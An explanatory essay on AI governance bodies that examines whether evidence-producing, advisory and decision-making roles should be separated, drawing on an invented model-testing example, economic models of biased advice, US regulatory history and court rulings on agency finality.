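# Separating evidence, advice and binding authority in AI governance bodies

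## The three roles of producing evidence, advising and deciding

AI governance is the set of laws, institutions and voluntary arrangements through which governments and others try to steer the development and use of artificial intelligence. It has gained many specialised bodies since 2023. The United Kingdom and the United States run institutes that test frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. The United Nations has a scientific panel. Under its AI Act, the 2024 law that regulates AI across the bloc, the European Union has a scientific panel, a board of member states and an enforcement office. Some of these bodies produce evidence, some give advice, and a few can give a company an order and fine it for refusing.

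A body has an evidential role when it finds and reports facts, such as what a model can do, without saying what anyone should do about them. It has an advisory role when it recommends a course of action but has no legal power to require it. Binding authority is the legal power to make decisions that others must obey, with sanctions for those who do not. Many bodies have a mixed mandate, meaning that they hold two or more of these roles or that their founding text leaves unclear which they hold. *Foundations for the future* (Stix, 2021) instead divides future AI institutions by purpose, into coordinators, analysers, developers, investigators and hybrids. But a body can coordinate by circulating evidence, making recommendations or setting rules, and a company that deals with it will want to know which.

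The question became pressing in 2026, when public bodies began to gain powers to act on evidence about AI models. On 2 August the European Commission gained powers to fine the providers of the most advanced models and to have a model withdrawn, and in October the British government tabled a clause that would let it inspect AI companies and test their systems, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but did not make it public. Outsiders therefore could not check what was supposed to happen after a bad test result.

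### From a test result to an order

Suppose a company wants to release a new model. Before the release, a testing institute runs the model ten times on a practice computer network (pre-deployment testing). In six runs, the model completes a cyberattack from start to finish. An adviser reads the institute's report and recommends that the company delay the release by three months while it strengthens the safeguards. An authority then orders the delay, under penalty of a fine.

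The institute has produced a finding, and findings are judged on accuracy. Here that means checking whether the model really succeeded six times, whether the practice network worked as intended, and whether another team would get a similar result. A reader can accept the finding while thinking the danger of AI cyberattacks is overblown, and even someone who wants the model banned can reject it because the testers miscounted.

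A recommendation has to be useful to the person who asked for it, and good evidence does not guarantee that. For example, a recommended three-month delay may protect nobody if an equally capable model is already free to download. The order has to be lawful. The authority must have the legal power to give it and must follow the required procedure, which will often include hearing the company. An order can meet these requirements and still be unwise, and a court can strike down a wise order that the authority had no power to give.

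Suppose someone had left a password in plain view on the practice network, making the attack far easier than it would be in the real world. The finding is then wrong, and the institute has to correct it and explain itself to those who relied on it. The adviser may still have reasoned well from the report, and the order may have been lawful on the evidence then available, though it cost the company three months of sales. An adviser answers mainly to the client, who can stop asking for advice. An authority answers to the courts and usually to a parliament. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee took the view that the largest decisions, about which risks society should accept, must ultimately rest with a government "accountable to Parliament" and informed by research institutions.

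### Where value judgments enter

A result of "6 of 10" does not by itself imply "delay". Someone has to decide what success rate is too high, and that decision depends heavily on information from outside the test. Let *p* be the chance that an attack with the model's help succeeds, *H* the expected harm over the three months if every such attack succeeded, and *C* the loss from the delay, including lost sales and whatever users would have gained from the model in that time. On the crude assumption that a delay prevents the harm entirely, delay is the better choice when *pH* is greater than *C*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *C/H*.

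The test estimates only *p*. If the success rate is 0.6, an adviser who puts *C/H* at 0.3 will recommend delay, while one who puts it at 0.8 will recommend release. Both can accept the test results, and more runs would reconcile them only if the estimate of *p* fell below 0.3 or rose above 0.8. Part of their disagreement may be factual, for instance about how many criminals would use the model. The rest is about how much harm to some people is worth how much benefit to others, which no experiment measures. Regulators in many fields therefore distinguish risk assessment, which is estimating how likely and how severe a harm is, from risk management, which is choosing what to do about it in light of values, costs and law.

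The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety, starting with the lack of definitions of acceptable harm and of risk thresholds. Without these, a tester who writes "high risk" on a report has in effect set a threshold, even if no one asked them to.

The steps before the threshold also involve value judgments, because someone has to choose what to test for. Testing for cyberattacks and not, say, for the ability to manipulate voters is one such choice. The US testing centre is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI, until recently CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its evaluations for national security focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical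 weapons". A model that treated loan applicants unfairly could pass every test of that kind. Private firms can also help decide what counts as evidence, as one has for chemical risk. In October 2026 the company Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) that came out of a partnership with the centre. It is meant to help government agencies determine a model's risk in chemistry, as FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported.

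The reported success rate also depends on how attempts are counted. In the invented test, the model succeeds in 60% of single attempts. If attempts are independent, an attacker who can try three times has a probability of 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%, of succeeding at least once. Both figures are accurate, so which one the institute puts in the headline depends on which attacker it has in mind and how worried it thinks readers should be.

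Ten runs leave much uncertainty about the model's success rate. With 6 successes, an exact 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 26% to about 88%. If the true rate were one half, about 38% of such tests would still produce six or more successes. Suppose a minister wants a yes or no answer on whether the model succeeds more often than not. The institute could raise a false alarm or miss a real danger, and how much evidence it should demand before saying "yes" depends on which mistake is worse. Philosophers of science call this the problem of inductive risk.

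The institute can avoid the minister's question by publishing the count and the interval without a verdict, which is a good reason for bodies that produce evidence to report numbers with their uncertainty. The earlier choices still remain. But the roles can stay distinct even though the test involves value judgments, because someone with a political mandate can choose the subject openly before any result exists. The UN General Assembly did so in its *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), which limited the UN panel's work to the non-military domain. Whether or not one agrees with the restriction, its origin is public, and no panel member can adjust it later to suit a finding.

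### Separation in thought, in staffing and in institutions

People who want the roles kept apart can mean different things. The mildest version is conceptual separation, in which one office or person does all the work but writes the finding, the recommendation and the order separately, so that readers can tell the result ("6 of 10") from the judgement ("too dangerous"). This takes almost no extra work, but it doesn't stop an official who already favours a delay from picking an easy practice network.

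Separation of staff puts the testers and the officials who decide under different managers in the same body, and whoever will sign the order cannot edit the test report. Both groups still share a director and a budget. Separation of institutions gives the testing institute its own leadership, money and legal basis, and officials at the authority cannot reassign a tester whose result they dislike. This arrangement is the most expensive and probably the slowest.

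The UN largely separates these roles by institution. Its scientific panel writes an annual report and presents it at a different body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments and others discuss what to do. The panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity. The UN General Assembly appoints them and has excluded UN employees from membership. In the European Commission, the AI Office does both the evaluating and the ordering. According to the Commission, the office can request access to a model to evaluate it and can then require the provider to reduce the risks. Any separation between the two roles therefore has to come from assigning them to different staff or from treating them as distinct questions.

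An organisation chart does not settle the matter either. CAISSI is an independent division of the US Commerce Department, but PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, which required no change in law.

### Where six bodies stand

The UN panel is the easiest to classify, because the resolution behind it requires a report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The role of the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is also fairly clear, as a minister told Parliament in April 2026 that it was to build an evidence base to inform government decisions (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The EU AI Board consists of member state representatives, and its task under the AI Act is to "advise and assist" (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 66*).

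CAISI is harder to classify. It tests models under voluntary agreements, which produces evidence, and helps to write guidelines and voluntary standards, which is closer to advice. NIST also asks it to represent US interests abroad, to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. CAISI therefore measures the risks of American models and also argues against foreign rules that those measurements might support.

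The EU's Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts, also mixes roles, though to a lesser degree. It helps develop benchmarks and other evaluation methods and advises on how to classify models, according to activeMind.legal's *Article 68*. It can also alert the AI Office to systemic risks, as the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* explains, and such an alert is partly a finding and partly a prompt to act. The AI Office is a function of the Commission with no separate legal identity. The Act treats every reference to the office as a reference to the Commission, so the office's orders are the Commission's orders.

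The table goes by mandate, and leaves aside how much attention anyone pays to the body.

| Body | Role | What it produces | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | Evidential | An annual report on the science, without prescriptions | UN General Assembly |
| UK AISI | Evidential | Model tests and research; it is not a regulator | Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee |
| CAISSI | Mixed: evidential and advisory | Voluntary model tests, guidelines, help with standards | NIST |
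| EU AI Board | Advisory | Recommendations and written opinions | artificialintelligenceact.eu |
| EU Scientific Panel | Mixed: evidential and advisory | Alerts, evaluation methods, advice on classification | European Commission |
| European Commission's AI Office | Binding authority | Requests for information, required measures, fines | European Commission |

### Formal authority and real influence

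Formal authority comes from law, and anyone can look up who has it in statutes and decrees. Influence, the ability to change what others do, need not follow the statutes. In June 2026, Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent did not directly oversee AI testing but was the point of contact when Amazon had concerns about safety issues at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models.

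Evidence can also have this kind of influence. In a version of the invented test without the authority, the institute publishes its 6 of 10. An insurer reads the report and refuses to cover the company, two banks cancel their contracts, and the company delays the release by three months. The outcome is the same as before, but nobody has given an order and a court may find nothing to review. The finding has become de facto binding, meaning it has no legal force but companies obey it because they would lose too much by ignoring it.

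Some real arrangements fall between that case and a formal order. The European Commission reports that in August 2025 it and the AI Board confirmed that a voluntary code of practice was an adequate way for providers of general-purpose AI models to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act, and that most of the relevant providers have signed it. Providers that don't sign must show that they comply in some other way.

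Authority can also have an effect without being used. The AI Office prefers to start with technical discussions with providers and keeps its formal powers for cases where discussion is not enough. Providers know the office could use those powers, and presumably consider this when they hear its suggestions. UK AISI has no such powers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities by testing unreleased models, but it relies on companies to grant access voluntarily, and any company could lawfully withhold its next model.

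## Reasons to separate the roles, and what separation costs

If companies can turn a testing institute away, the obvious remedy is to let it demand access and fine those that refuse. Parliament could go further and let the institute order the delays its results seem to call for, so that its reports don't go unread in another department. People who want the roles kept apart argue that these powers would make the institute's evidence worse. Americans were already having this argument about nuclear power in the 1950s, and the US government has since reorganised several agencies because of it, so there is some historical evidence for testing the claim.

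### How a mixed mandate does harm

Suppose the institute in the invented test also licenses models, and it cleared the company's previous model in the spring. In the autumn it retests that model with better methods. A bad result would mean that its own officials had let a dangerous product onto the market. The staff could skew or delay the finding without falsifying anything. They could pick a harder practice network, stop at ten runs when a hundred would have settled the matter, or keep the report in draft until after the next budget. Officials who had blocked the model would have the opposite motive, because a clean result would show that they had cost the company sales without good reason.

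Companies also have reason to tell a tester less if it can fine them. Suppose a company discovers a flaw in its safeguards and values the institute's help in fixing it at £2 million. If it sees a 10% chance that disclosure will lead to a £30 million fine, the expected cost is £3 million, so it keeps quiet. It would have told an institute that could not fine anyone. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had this problem in 1975, when it set up a scheme for pilots to report their own near misses. Pilots were wary of confessing mistakes to the body that could suspend their licences, so from 1976 the space agency NASA, which has no power over pilots, collected the reports instead and removed the names.

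Legal powers can also increase disclosure. A law can require companies to report flaws and punish failure to report more heavily than the flaw itself. This works only if the authority has a fair chance of discovering what a company hid. Unlike a pipeline leak, a worrying internal test of an unreleased model may leave no trace outside the company, so the threat of punishment is probably weaker unless employees come forward.

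A mixed mandate also gives officials a reason to present value judgments as science. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner called this the "science charade" in a 1995 article on toxic chemicals, arguing that US agencies presented policy choices as scientific results partly because courts and critics defer more readily to technical findings. An authority that writes its own evidence can do this easily, by writing "the model is unsafe" in its test report and then citing the report in its order. If a separate body does the testing, that claim has to be accepted by someone who doesn't need it to justify an order.

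Separating the roles can also make it easier to assign blame. After a cyberattack, a parliamentary committee will want to know whether the testers missed the capability or officials knew about it and accepted the risk. If one body issued one document, the committee may be unable to tell. Two bodies can also obscure responsibility if the testers say they only measured and the officials say they only relied on the testers. The committee can settle the question if there is a dated finding that officials received before they decided. A single body can produce that too, if it keeps its findings and its orders in separate documents.

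### What separation costs

The National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), better known as the Red Book, thoroughly examined the disadvantages of separating the roles. It studied how US agencies regulated chemicals that might cause cancer. Congress had asked whether to take risk assessment away from the regulators, and a committee of 14 looked at agencies that had organised the work in different ways.

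Separation loses information because assessors and regulators need to talk more than once. An official who is considering a shorter delay combined with a new filter needs to know how the model performs with the filter on, but nobody has tested that because the filter had not been proposed when the tests were run. A tester in the same organisation might do it that afternoon, while a separate institute with its own programme of work would require a formal request. The committee saw poor interaction, mismatched agendas and delays where assessors and regulators worked in different organisations, as in the early 1970s, when a separate workplace regulator used assessments from the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health.

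Separating the roles can cause delay. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) once tried an independent scientific tribunal, on the sweetener aspartame. The three outside scientists on the board heard the evidence and concluded that the agency should not approve aspartame. The process took over a year, and the parties argued at length about who should sit on the board, how objective its members were and what procedure they should follow. The commissioner then rejected the conclusion, disputing both the board's science and its reading of the law. An AI company might release its next model before such a board had agreed on its procedure.

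Separation also duplicates expertise. A regulator that gets its assessments from outside still needs scientists who can understand them, or it will misread an interval or a caveat. Some critics feared that in-house competence would decline once the assessment work moved elsewhere. The committee listed this as a perceived drawback. Its review did not detect such a decline, but was unlikely to detect one.

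The last drawback of separation is that an institute with no powers can be right and still be ignored, because nobody has to act on its findings. This worry underlies complaints about the gap between testing and enforcement in Britain. Governments can reduce the problem without merging the roles, for instance by requiring the authority to reply in writing to every finding.

### The Red Book, its successors and Jasanoff

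In the early 1980s, Congress had before it two proposals for outside scientific panels. One bill, H.R. 638, would have created a council of 15 full-time scientists to settle disputed scientific questions within 90 days. The council's answers would have bound the agencies. The American Industrial Health Council, an industry group, preferred a part-time panel at the National Academy of Sciences. The panel's findings would not have bound anyone, but agencies would have had to presume them valid until someone rebutted them.

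The committee recommended neither. It wanted agencies to keep a clear conceptual distinction between assessing a risk and choosing what to do about it, but it advised against moving assessment to a separate organisation. Its main reason was that moving the assessors would not remove policy from their work. Scientists could seldom measure what a trace of a chemical does to people over decades, so they extrapolated from what large doses did to animals. Several mathematical curves may fit the same animal data but imply very different risks at low doses. An assessor who wants to be cautious picks the curve that implies the higher risk, which is partly a policy choice. The committee called such choices "risk assessment policy". A new organisation would still have to make them and, in the committee's words, "would then have to become politically accountable". AI testers extrapolate in a similar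 way when they infer from a practice network what a model could do to a real one.

The National Research Council's committee proposed written guidelines, rather than a new institution, to fix the choice of method in advance for every agency. It also wanted standing panels of independent scientists to review major assessments before an agency announced what it planned to do. The panels' judgments would not be binding, but agencies would have to show that they had considered them. The committee therefore still wanted some institutional independence, but for the reviewers rather than the assessors.

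The committee found that no administrative structure had a clear advantage, but its evidence was thin. The agencies differed in their laws, staff and history, there were no accepted criteria for comparing them, and the members relied especially on their own experience. The finding is a good reason not to expect much from reorganisation alone, but it doesn't show that structure makes no difference. The Red Book was still influential. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published its own document on risk assessment and management the following year, and EPA's history of the subject credits the Red Book with principles that the agency still uses.

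Two later committees of the council brought decision-makers further into the process. *Understanding Risk* (1996) dealt with technically sound assessments that didn't address a question anyone had. It recommended alternating analysis with deliberation among scientists, officials and the people affected, beginning with how to formulate the problem. *Science and Decisions* (2009) went further, advising agencies to start from the available options and then ask what assessment would help them choose. For the invented model, officials would first list delay, a filter and restricted release, and the institute would test the model under each. The 2009 committee kept the conceptual distinction and warned that officials' preferences must not sway the results. It is hard to let officials shape the questions without also influencing the answers, and a committee report can't solve that problem for every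 agency.

Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and technology studies, doubted that the distinction was firm enough to rely on this heavily. In *The Fifth Branch* (1990), she studied scientific advisory committees at EPA and the FDA. The Red Book's committee had accepted that assessment mixes science with policy, but hoped that guidelines would help readers tell them apart. Jasanoff argued that there is no fixed line between the two, because the parties to a dispute draw it as they argue. A company that expects to win among scientists will insist that a question is scientific, while an agency that expects to lose there will call it policy. The more successful committees in her study did not confine themselves to pure science, and worked out the limits of their task with the agency as they went.

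This objection is strong against the hope that a separate institute will deliver facts free of values, but weaker against separation as a way to address conflicts of interest. Officials who cleared a model have a motive to find it safe, wherever the line between science and policy is drawn, and different testers would not share that motive. A negotiated line can also be useful if people settle it before any results come in, as the UN did with its panel's remit.

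### A model of biased advice

Economists have asked how much a decision-maker loses by relying on an adviser who wants something slightly different. In Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), a well-informed sender sends a message to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects them both. Suppose the sender is a testing institute and the receiver is a minister who must decide how long to delay a model, from zero to one year. The best delay for the minister is *θ*, which the institute knows. The minister knows only that every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. If the minister orders a delay of *a*, the minister's loss is (*a* − *θ*)². The institute would like a delay of *θ* + *b*, so its loss is (*a* − *θ* − *b*)². Both know the bias *b*. The institute can claim anything without penalty, and the minister can't check.

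With *b* = 0.1, the institute wants about five weeks more than the minister does. If the minister believed its numbers, the institute would have reason to add five weeks to each. If the minister subtracted five weeks to compensate, the institute would add ten. The institute therefore has no incentive to report exact numbers honestly, though it can still honestly report a broad range.

Suppose the institute may say only "short" or "long", and let *x* be the value of *θ* at which it is indifferent between them. The minister picks the middle of the lower interval, *x*/2, on hearing "short" and the middle of the upper interval, (1 + *x*)/2, on hearing "long". The institute is indifferent when its own ideal, *x* + *b*, lies halfway between these two delays, which gives *x* = 1/2 − 2*b*, or 0.3. The minister then orders a delay of 0.15 or 0.65 of a year. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura,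 2007) works through the same case and puts the minister's expected loss at 37/1200, or about 0.031.

More generally, the best the two can do is to use *N* distinguishable messages, where *N* is the largest whole number for which 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is less than 1. The expected loss is

1/(12*N*²) + *b*²(*N*² − 1)/3.

The first term is what the minister would lose if the messages split the range into equal parts. The second arises because bias makes the parts unequal. When *b* is 0.25 or more, only one message remains, so the advice carries no information and the minister loses 1/12, the same as if she ignored it.

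The minister could instead let the institute decide. It would always order *θ* + *b*, and the minister would lose exactly *b*². *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein 2002) showed that handing over control beats asking for advice as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to the decision-maker's uncertainty. In this example, the second term of the formula is at least *b*² when there are two or more messages, so the minister always loses more with informative advice than with delegation. Delegation is worse only when *b*² exceeds 1/12, which means a bias above about 0.29.

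| Bias *b* | Messages *N* | Loss with advice | Loss with full delegation | Loss with delegation up to a ceiling of 1 − *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 | 0.0025 | 0.0023 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.061 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 |

On these figures, a minister should let a mildly biased institute decide, which is the opposite of what advocates of separation want. The last column shows a compromise in which the minister announces in advance that the institute may order any delay up to 1 − *b*. The expected loss is then *b*² − 4*b*³/3, which at a bias of 0.3 is lower than under either advice or full delegation. A legislature can do something similar by capping what an agency may order. The minister has to honour the cap, though. Dessein found that a decision-maker who hands over control but keeps a veto usually ends up worse off,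 unless the conflict is extreme.

Other arrangements change the ranking again. Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009) compared a mediator, whose recommendation the parties may ignore, with an arbitrator, whose recommendation they have promised to follow, and found that a mediator improves on direct talks only when the conflict is large enough. In *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy*, a minister receives a junior official's reports through a senior official with the opposite bias. The way the senior official filters the reports makes the junior more forthcoming, and for some range of disagreement the minister does better by listening than by delegating.

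### When someone can check the findings

A claim of "6 of 10" comes with logs, and another team can rerun the test. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* notes that economists treat such cases in a separate literature, which began with work by Grossman and Milgrom in 1981. In this literature, an adviser can withhold evidence but cannot lie about it.

Suppose the minister responds to silence by ordering a delay *s*. The institute wants long delays, so it will disclose any proof that the right delay is longer than *s*. It will hide only evidence for shorter delays, so silence implies that the right delay is, on average, below *s*. The minister therefore lowers *s*, which leads the institute to disclose more evidence, and this repeats until the minister orders no delay in response to silence. By then the institute has disclosed everything. The minister now loses nothing by relying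 on advice but would still lose *b*² by delegating, so it is better for the minister to keep the decision, however small the institute's bias. For an AI authority, the right to see logs and repeat tests may therefore be worth more than a change to the organisation chart.

The argument fails if the minister doesn't know what evidence exists. To the minister, an institute that ran ten kinds of test and reported three looks the same as one that ran only three. Registering tests before running them would help.

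Several other assumptions fit AI testing badly. An institute never knows *θ* exactly, and the dangers from cyberattacks and biological weapons do not lie on one scale. The minister may not know the size of the institute's bias, or even whether it leans towards alarm or towards the company. Squared losses make a delay that is a month too long as bad as one that is a month too short, which is wrong if the harm from early release is irreversible. Institutes also test model after model and have a reputation to lose, which should make them more honest than an adviser who gives advice only once.

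The model's most damaging assumption is that the institute knows the same things whoever decides. If companies hide flaws from a body that can fine them, delegation makes the institute less informed, and the *b*² in the table is too low. The model also includes only the minister's losses, and it leaves out whether an unelected institute should be setting limits on a company at all.

### The Atomic Energy Commission

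Under a 1954 law, the US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted civilian nuclear power and licensed the reactors. In 1956 its advisory committee on reactor safety reported that it did not have enough information to be sure a planned reactor near Detroit would be safe. The commission granted the construction permit anyway and refused to release the report. Congress responded in 1957 by making the committee a statutory body and requiring it to publish its reports on licence applications, but left both promotion and licensing with the commission.

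In 1961 the commission put its regulatory staff under a separate director. This separated the staff, in the sense used earlier, but both sides still answered to the same five commissioners. In 1965 the commission decided not to publish an update to a 1957 study of the worst possible reactor accident. The update's estimates were more alarming than the original's, and the public did not see it until 1973. By then safety researchers from the commission's own laboratories had testified to doubts about emergency cooling systems, and many in Congress no longer trusted the commission to judge reactors that it was also promoting. A 1974 law split the commission into the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licensed reactors, and a research agency.

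These events are good evidence that a body with a stake in a technology will withhold unfavourable findings, and that separate staff under shared leaders may not prevent it. They are much weaker evidence about whether the split worked. Many of the same people moved to the new regulator. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission reported that some of the old promotional attitude still influenced regulation. On the other hand, in January 1979 the new regulator had withdrawn its endorsement of the summary of a reassuring study of reactor risk, which the old commission had ordered in 1972. That looks like the independence Congress wanted, but the new regulator had itself published the final version of the study in 1975. Accident rates can't show whether the split worked either, because the industry changed at about the same time as its regulator. Demand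 for electricity slowed, costs rose, and utilities cancelled every reactor they ordered from 1974 to the end of the century.

### The Minerals Management Service

The Minerals Management Service leased the US seabed to oil companies, collected the revenue and enforced the safety rules. In April 2010 a blowout on the Deepwater Horizon rig released about 4.9 million barrels of oil into the Gulf of Mexico. A month later Interior Secretary Ken Salazar decided to split the service, citing its conflicting missions, as The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (2011) recounts. Leasing, safety enforcement and revenue collection ended up in three separate offices.

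The Denver Post's *Tracking down Minerals Management Service's dysfunctional history of drilling oversight* (2010) reported that the service had accepted a BP spill plan that listed walruses among the marine mammals of the Gulf and did not discuss how to stop a deepwater blowout. A consultant had warned six years earlier that the device meant to stop blowouts might fail in deep water, but the service required no changes. The newspaper also found that the service had suppressed warnings from its own scientists. Juliette Kayyem, a homeland security official who worked on the spill response, blamed the combination of roles. When one body does both jobs, Kayyem said in E&E News' *Shrunken offshore energy regulator faces an outsize challenge*, "the push to focus on the licensing starts to overwhelm".

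But the weak oversight could also have other explanations. Middlebury College's *Why Agencies Fail* discusses an interview with Chris Oynes, who had run the service's Gulf office, and argues that the service was doing what members of Congress from the region expected when it sped up permits. If so, a separate safety office would have had to deal with the same members. The presidential commission on the spill also found that the service lacked money and technical expertise. And the revenue collectors, whose work was a prominent part of the conflict of interest, already had their own division, based largely in Colorado. Carrigan (2012), in *Structured to Fail?*, set out to test the common belief that combined mandates cause regulatory failure, because governments had acted on it by reorganising regulators after the financial crisis, the Gulf spill and the Fukushima nuclear accident. Studying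 only such cases leaves out combined agencies that had no disaster and separate ones that did.

The years since the split provide little evidence about whether it reduced the risk of large spills. One spill of this size occurred during the service's roughly 28 years. Safety enforcement then had its own bureau for almost 15 years without another. If the risk had stayed at one such disaster in 28 years, the chance of going 15 years without one would still have been about 59%.

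In July 2026 Interior Secretary Doug Burgum reunited the leasing and safety bureaus as the Marine Minerals Administration (Stevenson, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*, 2026). The merger was meant partly to streamline oversight, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *DOI Announces New Agency Unifying BOEM and BSEE* (2026). Newsday reported that environmental groups saw it as a return to the service's troubled past. Leading Democrats asked Congress's watchdog to investigate, according to *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization* (Jared Huffman's office, 2026). The merger offers a second comparison, but major spills are too rare to show its effects, so researchers will have to look at inspections, penalties and suppressed reports.

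The oil and nuclear cases also have limited relevance to AI governance because both agencies combined regulating an industry with promoting or profiting from it. A body that tests models and can also block them has a conflict between its evidence and its past decisions, but it need not have an interest in the industry's growth. The US Commerce Department's testing centre is closer to those agencies because it also has the job of resisting burdensome foreign rules on American technology.

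### The National Transportation Safety Board

The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents, determines their probable causes and recommends changes, but it cannot regulate. Congress created it in 1967 with ties to the Department of Transportation, then passed a law in 1974 cutting those ties because it reasoned that investigators must be free to criticise the department. The board can subpoena evidence, which shows that a government can let a body compel information without letting it set rules. Litigants can't use the board's accident reports in civil suits for damages, so companies have somewhat less to fear from cooperating. Airlines and manufacturers supply the investigations with technical staff who have knowledge the board lacks, but this creates an obvious conflict of interest.

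The Secretary of Transportation must answer the board's recommendations in writing within 90 days and give reasons for any refusal. This is a form of "comply or explain", a rule that the recipient of a recommendation must follow it or say why not. By the board's own count, recipients have adopted more than 80% of its recommendations. That is impressive for a body without regulatory powers, but it may partly reflect the board choosing recommendations it expected to succeed, or companies adopting changes they were planning anyway.

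Separating advice from authority can delay safety measures. After two commuter trains collided in Connecticut in 1969, the National Transportation Safety Board, which can recommend rules but not issue them, called for automatic systems that stop a train when the driver makes a mistake. It repeated the recommendation for nearly four decades. Congress required the technology on many lines only in 2008, after a collision in Los Angeles killed 25 people, and the railways finished installing it in 2020. A board with the power to issue rules would presumably have moved faster. Whether it should have is less clear, because the railway regulator put the costs at about twenty times the safety benefits. The board could argue for safety and leave others to decide whether the money would save more lives elsewhere.

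Flying in the United States became far safer over the same period, but aircraft, pilot training and air traffic control also improved, and there was no second board with regulatory powers to compare it with. Unlike AI testers, the board seldom depends on a company's goodwill to learn that something went wrong, because a plane crash is nearly impossible to hide and leaves wreckage that others can examine.

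## How courts tell advice from a binding decision

Judges in the United States and the European Union look at an output's effects as well as its label when they decide whether it is advice or a binding decision. They know that agencies have an incentive to call an output advice, because courts usually decline to review advice. An airline that ignores a recommendation from the National Transportation Safety Board breaks no law, so it has little reason to ask a court to cancel the recommendation. A company has more reason to go to court if it loses a permit because of an institute's finding, or if an agency issues "guidance" and then penalises anyone who departs from it. The company will want judges to treat the output as a decision, because a decision needs a legal basis and a proper procedure.

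### Advisory committees in US law

Under the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, now in the U.S. Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees* (2024), the US government may use committees of outside advisers "solely for advisory functions" unless a statute or presidential directive specifically provides otherwise. Only the President or a federal officer may decide what to do about the matters a committee reports on. A committee must file a charter before it meets, and if its duties go beyond advice, the charter must specify the authority for those duties.

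Congress can use the exception to give a committee's recommendations legal force. It did this for recommendations on the preventive care that US health insurers must cover, the subject of *Kennedy v. Braidwood* (2025). Even where Congress hasn't done this, the Act requires the President or a delegate to tell Congress, within a year after a presidential committee publishes a report, what the government proposes to do or why it will do nothing. The Secretary of Transportation has only 90 days to answer the safety board under a similar comply-or-explain rule.

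The Act doesn't cover committees made up entirely of permanent federal employees, so it doesn't cover a team of government model testers. For such a team, as for agencies generally, the question is whether a particular output counts as a decision.

### When a finding changes legal rights

US federal law lets people challenge "final agency action", and courts use a test from the Supreme Court's *Bennett v. Spear* (1997) to decide which actions are final. An action is final if it completes the agency's decision-making, which rules out drafts, and either determines rights or obligations or has legal consequences. *Pursuing Pragmatic Finality in Agency Action* (Hickman and Thomson, 2023) describes this test as the framework for contemporary law.

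The case began with an irrigation scheme that the Bureau of Reclamation ran on the Klamath River, in Oregon and California. The Bureau had to consult the Fish and Wildlife Service because two endangered species of fish lived in the scheme's waters. In 1992 the Service issued a "biological opinion" that the scheme was likely to jeopardise the fish, and proposed minimum water levels for two reservoirs. The Bureau agreed to maintain them. Ranchers and irrigation districts who expected to lose water then sued over the opinion. The government replied that the Service had only given advice and that the Bureau had decided what to do with the water.

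This was formally correct, since the bureau could have rejected the opinion. But the opinion came with a statement that allowed the bureau to harm some of the fish if it followed the Service's conditions. Without that permission, anyone who knowingly killed one risked a fine or prison. The Court concluded that the opinion altered "the legal regime to which the action agency is subject", and let the ranchers challenge it. The justices relied on the permission and the penalties to show that the opinion was final. They also observed that agencies very rarely go against such opinions, but used this to show that the Service had probably caused the ranchers' loss.

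Three years earlier, in *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), the same court had refused to review a commission's list of military bases to close. The President could accept or reject the list only as a whole, and it changed nobody's legal position until he accepted it. The list may well have influenced the President as much as the biological opinion influenced the bureau, but it didn't expose anyone to prosecution.

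A finding can have legal consequences even if the agency that requested it disagrees. In *Dow AgroSciences v. National Marine Fisheries Service* (2011), the Fourth Circuit held that insecticide manufacturers could challenge the fisheries service's opinion even though the EPA planned to adopt only some of its recommendations. The service had advised the EPA that three insecticides would jeopardise 27 of 28 protected salmonid species, and recommended no spraying within 500 feet of the fish's habitat from the ground or 1,000 feet from the air. Anyone who followed the EPA's rules but not the service's conditions would lose protection from prosecution, so the manufacturers could sue. In 2013 the court set the opinion aside because the service had not adequately explained several of its assumptions.

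Courts can treat even a finding of fact as a binding decision. In *Army Corps of Engineers v. Hawkes* (2016), a company wanted to dig peat in Minnesota, and the Corps determined that the land contained federally protected waters. The Corps did not order the company to do anything, but the opposite finding would have protected the company from government enforcement for five years. The U.S. Supreme Court held that being denied this protection was a legal consequence and that the company could sue.

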